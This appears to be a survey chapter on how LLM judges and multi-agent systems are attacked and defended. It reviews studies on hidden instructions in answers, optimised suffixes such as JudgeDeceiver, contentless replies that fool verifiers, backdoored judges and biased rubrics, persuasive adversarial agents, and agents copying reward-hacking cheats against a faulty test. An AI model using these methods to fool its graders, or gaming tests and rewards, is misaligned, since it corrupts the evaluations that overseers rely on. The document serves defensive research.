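A judge model receives its instructions, the question and the candidate answers as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where each answer begins and ends, but the model processes the labels and the answers in the same way, so it may follow an instruction inside an answer instead of grading it as part of the answer. Every agent that scores its peers' answers has the same weakness.

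*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* points out that digital signatures and encryption don't protect against these answers, because the hostile text comes from an author who is allowed to submit it. The attacker in that study can change only its own answer and cannot see rival answers or edit the judge's instructions.

A very small experiment shows that the failure has little to do with ability. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) put simple sums into PDF files, some with an instruction in white text that a human reader cannot see. GPT-4o agreed that 1 + 2 = 3 when the file contained no instruction, but called it false when the hidden text told it to.

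When the researchers gave the models screenshots of two of the files, none could see the white text. Converting documents to images therefore removes this kind of hidden instruction, but images can also carry attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that images altered to raise the scores given by a small open model also worked against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

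### Embedded instructions

The simplest attack is to write an instruction to the judge into the answer. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested this on five judges, using 50 items from each of four tasks. An attack counted as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison. The second column of figures is for instructions that a search program refined using the judge's responses.

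| Judge | Plain instruction | Refined by search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |

Each figure comes from 200 trials, so the margin of error is six or seven points, wider than the three to five that the paper gives. The gap between the three open models and the two commercial ones is much larger than that. Results also varied by task. Plain instructions worked 63.4% of the time on questions about human preferences and 38.9% on code review, where the judge has more to check.

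All five judges are now old, and some of their successors resist such attacks much better. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, with and without a hidden instruction. They altered the font so that a human saw a harmless notice where the software read the instruction. The instruction raised the score to 8 or more for 70.9% of the papers that Gemini 3 Flash had first scored below 8 out of 10. The equivalent figure was 67.3% for GPT-4o mini, but only 1.8% for GPT-5.4.

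GPT-5.4 is a harsh reviewer, so its scores had to rise more to reach 8. But it raised its score at all for only 9.5% of the papers, and some of those increases may be ordinary variation, since the figure counts only increases and not decreases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant. The instruction's position also mattered. With Gemini 3 Flash, an instruction at the end of the paper raised 87% of low-scoring papers to 8 or more, compared with about 70% for one at the top.

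*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges in November 2026. Four were ordinary language models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 were *decision models*, which return probabilities for fixed options without writing text and cost much less to run. In 300 comparisons, the wrong answer ended with a note claiming that someone had already verified it. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that the note reversed for some of these judges and for a small open model. It also gives each judge's accuracy without the note on JudgeBench, a test of hard factual and reasoning comparisons.

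| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Verdicts reversed by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 2.3% |
| DReX-Max (decision model) | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 82.3% | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide (decision model) | 79.7% | 49.0% |
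| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6% | 77.3% |

A judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of how hard it is to trick. Haiku 5.5 is less accurate than Mercury-Decide but much harder to trick. An operator therefore has to test for this weakness separately, especially because small judges are attractive for systems that grade every answer from every agent.

The low figures may not hold against other attacks. Haiku's accuracy on the test items rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present, which suggests it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. The note was always on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with such a note would score perfectly. An attacker might exploit this habit by getting similar text into an honest agent's answer, for instance in a debate where agents quote each other. Subramanian also used only three fixed texts, so the results do not show how these judges would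 fare against an attacker who keeps adjusting the text.

### Filters and separation

Defences against embedded instructions either block suspicious answers or help the judge distinguish its own instructions from text in the candidate answers. Maloyan and Namiot tried three filters. One flagged text that was unusually predictable or unpredictable to a language model, one flagged typical command phrases, and one used a trained classifier. Together they still missed 18.5% of the plain instructions and 42.1% of those refined by search. Filters can also block honest answers. The phrase filter flags commands to output a number, which an answer to a programming question might well contain.

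*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* compared eight defences and found that none was best for security, accuracy and efficiency together. Breaking the text into different tokens before the judge reads it stopped the most attacks but substantially reduced accuracy on honest answers. Asking a language model whether each answer contained an attack gave a better balance, but required one more model call per answer, or ten extra calls per question with ten agents.

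Marking the boundaries of each candidate takes fewer resources, but an attacker can imitate the marks. One of Subramanian's texts mimicked the formatting that introduces a system's own instructions. It reversed 42.8% of Qwen3.5-4B's correct verdicts, but at most 5.1% for the five most resistant decision models. Software can remove such formatting from candidates before they reach the judge, but not instructions written in ordinary prose.

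Another option is to add a sentence or two to the judge's instructions telling it to ignore any claims about grading. Subramanian gave every judge this warning, so the test does not show how much it helped, but it clearly did not protect Qwen3.5-4B.

### Text optimised against a judge

An attacker can also search for wording that raises the score, even if it makes no sense to a person. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of judges and security, including two from 2024 that established this approach.

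Vyas Raina and colleagues found phrases as short as four words that raised a judge's score for almost any text. They searched for the phrases using a model with 3 billion parameters, but the phrases also worked on larger models, including GPT-3.5. Judges that compared two answers were harder to trick than judges that scored one answer at a time. A filter for improbable text caught many of the phrases, but the researchers acknowledged that an attacker could search for effective phrases that also read naturally.

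The second, JudgeDeceiver, searched for text that read naturally and made the judge choose the attacker's answer wherever it appeared in the list. Since the attacker could not see the rival answers, the search used made-up ones. The method succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on four open models, and the detectors tested against it missed at least 40% of the attacks.

*Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) found lower rates in a later test of two judges with 3 billion parameters each. The attack program added random text to the end of the losing answer, then repeatedly swapped individual tokens in that text for ones that made the judge more likely to choose the answer. The table shows how often each kind of added text changed the verdict.

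| Text added to the losing answer | Qwen2.5 3B | Falcon3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Successful text with its tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Hand-written appeal to the judge | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Text optimised for the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The first two rows show that the order of the tokens matters, and that extra length or particular tokens alone do not explain the effect. JudgeDeceiver's rate here is about a quarter of its original rate, but Maloyan and colleagues describe it as a set of universal templates, so they may have tested a weaker version than one optimised for each question.

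This type of search needs the judge's output probabilities, which an operator can withhold. Other searches need only the scores, so an attacker who can submit many answers and see each score can keep the changes that raise it. Hiding scores from the agents and limiting repeat submissions would slow this down.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* found that standard attacks had little effect on Alibaba's commercial judge, but optimised text followed by long padding succeeded. Al Masoud and colleagues report that this combination raised average sub-scores from about 1.5 to more than 6, and that rewording the judge's instructions can shift attack success by up to 40 percentage points. An operator can test several wordings before deployment without adding to running costs, but an attacker can then optimise against the chosen one.

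### Replies with no content

Some judges approve answers that contain no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run failed. They were rewarding a model whenever a judge marked its answer as matching a reference solution. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept approving them. The model had learned to produce these replies because they earned rewards, without anyone designing an attack.

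They then gave ten such replies (a blank space, three punctuation marks and six stock phrases) to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Each judge saw the reference answer and only had to say whether the reply agreed with it. The last column shows each judge's accuracy on real answers from VerifyBench-Hard, a test for judges of this kind.

| Judge | False approvals, average | False approvals, worst case | Accuracy on real answers |
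|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 84.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 85.3% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 88.8% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 50.2% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM 7B (hardened) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 84.4% |

According to the paper's text, GPT-4o wrongly approved answers containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time. However, in the paper's detailed results, the highest rate for a punctuation mark is 24.4%, while the rate for a blank reply on grade-school mathematics is 35.9%. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, approved a blank reply to 66.8% of competition mathematics questions.

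Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the failure to judges that solve the question themselves instead of examining the reply. Such a judge reaches the reference answer on its own and reports a match. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question and left only the reply and the reference, Qwen2.5 72B's average false approval rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition mathematics. On open-ended reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question requires no extra resources, but judges often need it to grade answers outside mathematics.

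Asking judges to reason more did not reliably reduce false approvals. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority verdict from five attempts, the average false approval rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Training was the most effective remedy. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Master-RM 7B, on the mixture. The ten test replies were not in the training data, so the model had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject.

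Multi-sub RM started from the same model as Master-RM but trained on only the original 160,000 examples, so comparing the two shows the effect of the added examples. Ordinary training as a judge cut average false approvals from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the added examples cut them to 0.1%. Master-RM 7B scored slightly lower than Multi-sub RM on the easier version of VerifyBench (94.45% against 95.00%) and higher on the hard version. The training addresses only replies that lack content, so it gives no assurance that the judge will resist an embedded instruction or an optimised phrase.

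A group of agents can use an even simpler safeguard. MiniRep flags every response its software cannot extract an answer from, so it would catch a blank reply before any judge saw it.

### Judges corrupted before use

An attacker who can influence a judge's training can create a weakness to exploit. Al Masoud and colleagues describe BadJudge, a 2025 study that planted a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that raises the score whenever an answer contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a particular style. Corrupting 1% of the training examples tripled the attacker's score. An attacker with full control of the training raised its score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. The same method made safety filters pass most toxic content as safe.

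An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor in a judge, because the judge behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger. Anyone who downloads a judge or trains one on public data therefore has to trust whoever supplied the judge or the data.

Attackers can also target the grading instructions. Maloyan and Namiot found that the strongest attack method succeeded about 15 percentage points more often when the attacker could edit the judge's instructions as well as the answer. A 2026 study reviewed by Al Masoud and colleagues describes a subtler attack that makes small edits to a *rubric*, the written criteria a judge applies. The judge still did well on the benchmark used to approve the rubric, but its accuracy elsewhere fell by up to 27.9% on harmlessness questions and 9.5% on helpfulness questions. Independent evaluators judged the biased rubrics better written than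 the originals, so a human review might well have approved them.

A panel of separately trained judges limits the harm from a backdoor in one judge, provided the judges were not trained on the same corrupted data. It does not help with a biased rubric, because every judge on the panel would use the same rubric. In the study, a biased rubric misled three different models.

### Reference answers, executable tests and both orders

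A reference answer gives the judge something to compare a candidate with. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 wrote one reference per question without seeing the candidates, so they could not influence it. With these references, 11 of the 14 decision models reached 90.3% to 93.4% accuracy on JudgeBench, about level with the best reasoning judges. Jev's accuracy, for instance, rose from 82.3% to 91.4%.

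The reference is cheap when many candidates share it. Choosing among 16 answers cost $0.0051 per question with Jev and a reference, compared with $0.0827 with GPT-5.6 with reasoning as the judge. However, a reference is less useful when a question has several good answers. On RewardBench 2, which includes many such questions, Jev's accuracy dropped from 81.7% to 75.4% with a reference. If a model can write a reliable reference, the system could also return that reference as its answer.

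Those accuracy figures come from answers without hostile text. The judges that approved blank replies also had reference answers, so a reference is not a complete defence. A reference works better if the judge sees less of the attacker's writing. Software could extract the final answer, such as a number or a chosen option, and pass only that to the judge. The judge would then lose the explanation, which matters when the reasoning is part of the answer.

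A program that checks answers by fixed rules is a stronger defence, since it cannot follow instructions written in prose. But it may reject correct answers in a form it does not recognise. Zhao and colleagues found that a rule-based mathematics checker was 67.0% accurate on VerifyBench, compared with 94.2% for GPT-4o. On the hard version, the gap was smaller, with the checker at 76.0% and GPT-4o at 84.3%. For programming questions, the equivalent check is running the code against tests. An attacker may try to pass the tests without solving the problem, so the tests need to cover more than the cases the attacker can guess.

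Comparing two answers in both orders corrects a different fault, the tendency of some judges to favour whichever answer comes first or second. Reversing the order changed 38.6% of verdicts from Kev-4B (a small decision model), 9.7% from GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and 1.4% to 2.6% from the two reasoning judges. Averaging the results from both orders raised Kev-4B's accuracy by 1.8 to 5.5 percentage points on four benchmarks, but doubled the number of calls. This stops an attacker from benefiting from a lucky position, but it would do little against JudgeDeceiver, whose search favoured text that wins in any position.

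### Whether a panel helps

A panel of different models protects against a deceptive answer only if the answer fails to fool most of them. If a text fools each of five judges 30% of the time, independently, it fools a majority 16% of the time. If it fools each judge 60% of the time, it fools a majority 68% of the time, so the panel does worse than a single judge. If the same texts always fool all five, the panel fails as often as one judge but needs five times as many model calls.

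Maloyan and Namiot report large benefits from mixed panels. Their strongest attack succeeded 26.8% of the time against a panel of five models and 19.3% against a panel of seven. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats these figures and adds 39.4% for a panel of three. But the same attack fooled the five individual judges 59% of the time on average. If the judges failed independently, a majority would fail about 66% of the time, so voting alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The panels may have included more resistant models, or the panel figures may count only changed verdicts, which were rarer than shifted scores.

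Their more informative test was to take attacks that had worked on one judge and try them on another. A plain instruction that had fooled one open model fooled another 62.6% of the time, close to the 61.4% rate at which plain instructions fooled the open models in general. An attack's success on one judge was therefore almost no help in predicting its success on another, and the high rate reflects how weak the open models were. From open models to the two commercial ones, the rate was 28.7%, again close to the 31.1% at which those models failed in general. On this evidence, voting would help a panel of judges that each resist most attacks, but not a panel of weak ones.

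Optimised text can transfer much better between models. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, JudgeDeceiver text developed on Llama 3 8B succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4, so an attacker with one free model could have won a majority on a panel of all three. But in a comparison on safety filters, nonsense suffixes optimised for one model failed on the others.

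Weaknesses that many models share are a greater problem for panels. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) found that nearly all the judges it tested gave higher scores to longer answers and to italics, although their other preferences differed and sometimes conflicted. Attacks also transferred between judges better in one direction than in the other. The paper suggests that some judges were trained on text written by other judges and picked up their preferences. If so, models from different companies may be less independent than they appear.

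Even the strongest current judges share weaknesses. When Subramanian added fake citations to the worse of two answers, every general-purpose judge, including Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, changed about 30% of its verdicts. Some decision models changed slightly fewer. A panel of leading models would reject the crude note but might still accept the fake citation unless one member looked up the source.

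Before relying on a panel, an operator should therefore measure how often the same text fools several judges at once. This rate can't be worked out from each judge's own failure rate or from who made the judges. In Subramanian's test, the note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts but 27.8% of those of DReX v2.0, an earlier model in the same series.

### What a deceived judge does to stored scores

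A deceptive answer spoils one decision in a system without memory, but in a credibility system it also changes how much each agent counts later. If the judge approves a wrong answer, Ebrahimi and colleagues' score update raises the scores of the agents responsible for it.

In the earlier example of three adversaries and two honest agents, the honest agents take control after 12 wrong answers if the judge is perfect, and after about 24 if the adversaries deceive the judge on a quarter of the questions. If the adversaries deceive it on half the questions, their score gains and losses nearly cancel, and the honest agents may need hundreds of questions to take control. Above half, the adversaries' scores grow.

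Deceiving the judge also causes wrong answers after the judge has been replaced. Suppose the judge approves ten wrong answers in a row, which raises each adversary's score from 0.5 to 0.69, and the operator then replaces it with a perfect judge. The system will now give 22 more wrong answers before the honest agents take control, instead of 12.

The risk is realistic for the published system because its judge was GPT-4o mini, one of the models that followed the hidden instruction in most of the low-scoring papers. The judge also reads the agents' messages when it divides the blame among them, so an adversary could address the judge in those messages and keep such text out of the final answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a different kind of attack, prompting their adversaries to give plausible wrong answers.

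MiniRep has a similar exposure, because text that deceives its verifier raises both the attacker's weight in the current vote and its reputation.

Operators can limit the lasting harm by separating the choice of an answer from the update of scores. A fast judge can choose the answer, while agents' scores change only on questions with a reference answer or an executable test. If one question in five qualifies, the system learns a fifth as fast, but tricking the fast judge no longer earns credibility. If operators also keep the original answers and verdicts, they can regrade the answers after finding a flaw in the judge and recalculate every score from the beginning.

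## False arguments that persuade agents and judges

An adversarial agent can argue for a wrong answer in ordinary prose and persuade other agents before they vote. It does not have to give a judge hidden instructions or search for a phrase that confuses the judge.

Credibility weights apply to agents' final answers, so they cannot undo the effect of what the agents have already read. Suppose a system has learned to distrust one of four agents and gives its vote a weight of zero, while the other three start with the right answer. If the distrusted agent convinces two of them, the wrong answer still wins by two votes to one.

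*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) exposed nine models to three rounds of misleading arguments about hard multiple-choice questions. Even the most resistant model, GPT-4o, kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases. GPT-4o is now old, and *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models keep to their first answer more firmly. But these models also became much more persuasive when others could read their reasoning. An attacker that runs on a reasoning model may therefore be harder to convince and better at convincing others.

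### One agent that never changes its mind

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of how people in a group influence each other's opinions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* applies it to language models. Let bᵢ(t) be agent i's belief after round t, for instance the probability it gives to the right answer, and let sᵢ be its belief before any discussion. The next belief is

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) × [αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)].

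The number γᵢ measures agent i's attachment to its first view, and αᵢ sets how much of its current belief it keeps when it listens to others. Both lie between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of attention agent i gives to neighbour j, and each agent's weights sum to 1.

Suppose three honest agents and one attacker discuss a question with two options, and everyone reads everyone else. The attacker gives the right answer a probability of 0 and never updates. The honest agents start at 0.9, have no attachment to their first view (γ = 0), keep half of their current belief each round (α = 0.5) and divide their attention equally among the other three. They always share the same belief b, so the next one is

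0.5b + 0.5 × (b + b + 0)/3 = (5/6)b.

The honest agents' belief in the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.75, 0.63, 0.52 and then 0.43. A vote before the discussion would have gone to the right answer by three to one, but a vote after the fourth round goes unanimously to the wrong one. With more rounds, the belief approaches zero. The attacker needs no special ability or reputation, because the honest agents move a little closer to its view each round while its own view stays fixed.

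The table shows what happens with more honest agents, or if they pay less attention to the attacker.

| | No attachment to first view (γ = 0) | Some attachment (γ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest agents, equal attention | Wrong from round 4 | Belief settles at 0.54 |
| Seven honest agents, equal attention | Wrong from round 8 | Belief settles at 0.70 |
| Three honest agents, 10% of attention to the attacker | Wrong from round 12 | Belief settles at 0.75 |

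Both changes only delay the attacker's victory if the honest agents have no attachment to their first view. If they have some, they settle on a compromise between that view and the attacker's, and each change moves the compromise towards the right answer.

The attacker's influence also depends on its position in the group. When honest agents keep some attachment to their first views, the group's final average belief is a weighted average of everyone's first views. With four agents, γ = 0.2 and the other values unchanged, the attacker's share of that average is 55% in a fully connected group. In a star, where the outer agents hear only from the centre, the attacker's share is 75% at the centre and 43% at an outer point. In a very large group whose members divide their attention equally, the share falls to zero in a fully connected group or at an outer point of a star, but falls only to two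 thirds at the centre. Adding agents therefore gives little protection against a corrupted coordinator.

### How well the model fits, and what more agents can do

The researchers tested these predictions on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool. One agent in each group had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer for ten rounds. All agents reported a probability for each option after every round. The equation fitted these reports with an R² between 0.85 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers fitted it to only the first seven rounds and predicted the last three, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97. This second result is weaker evidence if most beliefs had already settled by round seven, because predicting no further change would also do well.

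They measured the attacker's success as the share of honest agents that it moved from a right answer to a wrong one, on questions that the whole group got right without an attacker. In groups of six, this share averaged 65% when the attacker was at the centre of a star, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% when it was at an outer point of the star, which is the order the model predicts.

The possible remedies under the model are to add honest agents, make them more stubborn, or reduce trust in the attacker. Increasing groups from four agents to eight generally reduced the attacker's success, but the reduction was smallest when the attacker was in the central position. Prompting honest agents to be stubborn and persuasive also helped most models, but hardly protected Ministral 14B, the smallest. However, stubbornness makes agreement harder and gives more influence to an honest agent that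 is stubborn and wrong.

*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which one persuasive adversary lowered a group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, as experiments in 2024 had already suggested. Simple defensive prompts did not reliably help either. Picking the best of several drafts and retrieving documents, two common ways of improving answers, could make the false arguments look more credible.

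The opinion model could reconcile the two results, because in it extra agents dilute the attacker only if they also take attention away from it. If a persuasive attacker keeps a third of everyone's attention however many agents join, its share of the outcome in the fully connected example falls from 55% to 40% and no further. More rounds don't help in this model, since they give the attacker more time to sway the other agents.

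### Adaptive trust

For the third remedy, the operator checks agents on questions with known answers and turns each agent's record into a trust weight. The system prints this weight next to the agent's messages, and the prompt tells the others to follow the answer with the most trust behind it. The researchers tried three versions:

- *Warm-up*: agents first answer ten test questions. An agent's trust is its accuracy squared, so 80% accuracy gives 0.64, and it then stays fixed.
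- *Sparse*: every agent starts at 0.5, and the operator updates trust on a random 20% of the real questions.
- *Combined*: trust starts from the warm-up and continues to change on a random 20% of questions.

In the table, a "patient" attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts to mislead. The figures are the attacker's success rates, averaged over the three network positions and both sets of questions.

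| Attacker and defence | Ministral 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no trust weights | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary, sparse | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Patient, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Patient, combined | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Fixed trust made the patient attacker far more dangerous than having no defence, and with GPT-OSS its success rate rose from 9% to 95%. A perfect warm-up gives the attacker a trust weight of 1, higher than that of most honest agents, and the prompt then instructs those agents to follow it. Continued updates reversed much of this increase, but for three of the five models the attacker still succeeded more often than it did without trust weights.

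The operator scores only the answer an agent gives before the discussion. An attacker that answers correctly at that point and then argues for a wrong answer would remain trusted, and the tests did not cover this case. Even an agent with low trust can persuade others, because the system labels its messages but does not remove them.

### A confident falsehood against a plain truth

False arguments can also persuade judges. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent explain the correct answer to a question neutrally while another forcefully defended a common misconception without expressing doubt. A judge running on the same model read both answers in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. They repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and with limits of 30 to 300 words per answer.

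Their main measure gives more weight to confident mistakes. It divides the judge's total confidence on the questions it got wrong by its total confidence on all questions. If a judge gets two questions out of ten wrong, with a confidence of 1.0 on those two and 0.5 on the rest, its error rate is 20% but its weighted rate is 2/6, or 33%. Most models did best on this measure when answers were limited to 90–120 words. Several did worse with longer answers, perhaps because the extra length gave the persuasive agent more room to argue. Phi-4 stayed fairly confident even when it chose the false answer.

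Even small models can therefore produce a falsehood that their own judge chooses over the truth. The false answer was always the forceful one, so the experiment does not show how much of this result is due to style. A judge already biased toward the misconception might have chosen it even if the agent had stated it plainly. Separating the effect of style from that of prior bias would require testing plain falsehoods and forceful truths as well.

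Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy when nobody is attacking. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict, while Grok cited Qwen-VL's reasoning ten times. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often changed correct answers to match their peers'.

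Models can conform to a group even without a persuasive argument. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which agents adopted whichever opinion was most popular. In two follow-up studies, this tendency led models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values. An attacker who controls several agents can exploit it by having them all state the same answer early. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how a group can go wrong without an attacker. Each model distorted opinions in its own way as it passed them on, and groups that were easy to sway built these distortions into a confident, wrong consensus. Groups whose members held to their first views moved much less.

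### A true sentence that misleads

A fact-checker might catch a false argument, but an attacker can also mislead a model with true statements. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. A model had correctly judged a piece of code to be vulnerable to HTML injection. The researchers then added a true note that one of the code's memory operations stayed within its limits. The model declared the code safe with a confidence of 0.98, although the injection flaw was still there.

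The attack targets a *warrant*, the unstated assumption that links evidence to a conclusion. An attacker model, GPT-5.6-luna, lists the warrants behind the correct answer and picks one that matters to the verdict and that the source gives some reason to doubt. It then writes up to ten sentences that qualify this warrant without stating a verdict, and tries them on the victim one at a time until one works.

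Hu and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,000 medical research questions and 1,000 pieces of code. The attack overturned an average of 54.9% of correct answers from proprietary models and 80.0% from open ones. The code results are weaker evidence than they seem because the open models classified only 54.4% of the samples correctly. Half of the samples were vulnerable, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and many of the overturned answers were probably little better than guesses.

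The medical results are more convincing. Proprietary models answered 71.4% of those questions correctly, and the attack overturned 57.8% of their correct answers. The attacker's first sentence overturned about 19%, so much of its success came from repeated attempts. When the attacker had to choose one sentence without feedback, it still overturned 26.8% of the correct answers from GPT-5.6-terra, the most accurate model on these questions. In a smaller test with three attempts per question, the attack succeeded 26.5 percentage points more often than neutral restatements of the same evidence, so chance variation between attempts does not explain its success.

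Checking whether each added sentence agrees with the source would stop few of these attacks. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna audit the sentences that had fooled it. For 83.1% of the medical sentences and 90.9% of the code sentences, it judged the sentence to be supported by the source and did not identify it as the added text. A different model might have caught more, since GPT-5.6-luna had also written the sentences.

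Debate among the agents increased the error rate. Hu and colleagues tested teams of three different models that had all answered correctly before the attack, where adding a misleading sentence then changed at least one model's answer. They selected cases so that exactly half of the teams were wrong before the debate. The debate turned 23.7% of the correct teams wrong and corrected only 4.7% of the wrong ones, raising the error rate from 50.0% to 59.5%. All three models had read the misleading sentence, so their agreement added no independent evidence. An operator could keep unvetted notes away from some of the agents, so that those agents' votes would not depend on the same sentence.

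### Why rejected answers should also be hidden

A system that rejects a bad answer may still leave it where other agents can read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong value the test expected, which their instructions forbade. In most experiments, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

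In one experiment, an AI reviewer checked each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) cheated too.

Every agent in that experiment saw a cheat, so the experiment provides no baseline for the 34%. With an empty record, the same model, GPT-5.6-luna, cheated in 4 of 68 cases (6%), but this rose to 30 of 68 (44%) when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Seeing the cheat could therefore have had a large effect or none, depending on whether the agents believed that passing the visible tests was enough.

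Other experiments isolate the effect of exposure better. When the record showed a cheat without any label, and the instructions did not mention acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, also without labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Acceptance made the cheat spread further. Agents copied an accepted cheat in 96% of cases, and in 68% when the record showed that an audit had overturned the acceptance.

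The effect varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Wrong answers to ordinary questions may also spread less easily than the cheat, because the cheat gave the agents a working solution to an otherwise impossible task.

These results suggest that a system should hide rejected answers from other agents as well as discount them in the vote. Vaid proposes testing this but has not done so. Self-Anchored Consensus does something similar, since an agent revises its answer using only the answers its filter has kept. However, if the reviewer wrongly rejects a correct minority answer, hiding it removes it from the discussion. A judge that does not take part in the discussion could keep access to the full record.

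Deleting an answer from the record does not help agents that have already read it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, and 32% if they had not. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Restarting an exposed agent may therefore remove most of the influence. A warning from an honest agent can also help if it comes early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

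### Voting before discussion

The surest way to keep a false argument from changing votes is to collect the votes before the agents discuss the question. Choi and colleagues argue that discussion doesn't improve accuracy, and if they are right, voting first loses little accuracy. They model each agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each option. The agent picks an option with probability proportional to its count, and after each round it adds its peers' answers to its counts.

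Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads answers from five peers with the same belief. On average, three of them are right, and the new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), still 0.6. A single discussion can move the belief up or down, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the belief a *martingale*. Now replace one of the five peers with an attacker that always gives the wrong answer. On average, only 2.4 answers are right, and the expected belief falls to 5.4/10, or 0.54. If the same happens to every honest agent, further discussion lowers the expected belief to 0.50 after two rounds and 0.48 after three.

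Discussion sometimes lowered accuracy even among honest agents. On arithmetic problems, five Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 99% with a plain vote, 76% after two rounds of open debate and 67% after three. Debate did better than the plain vote on some other tests, for example by about two points on medical questions.

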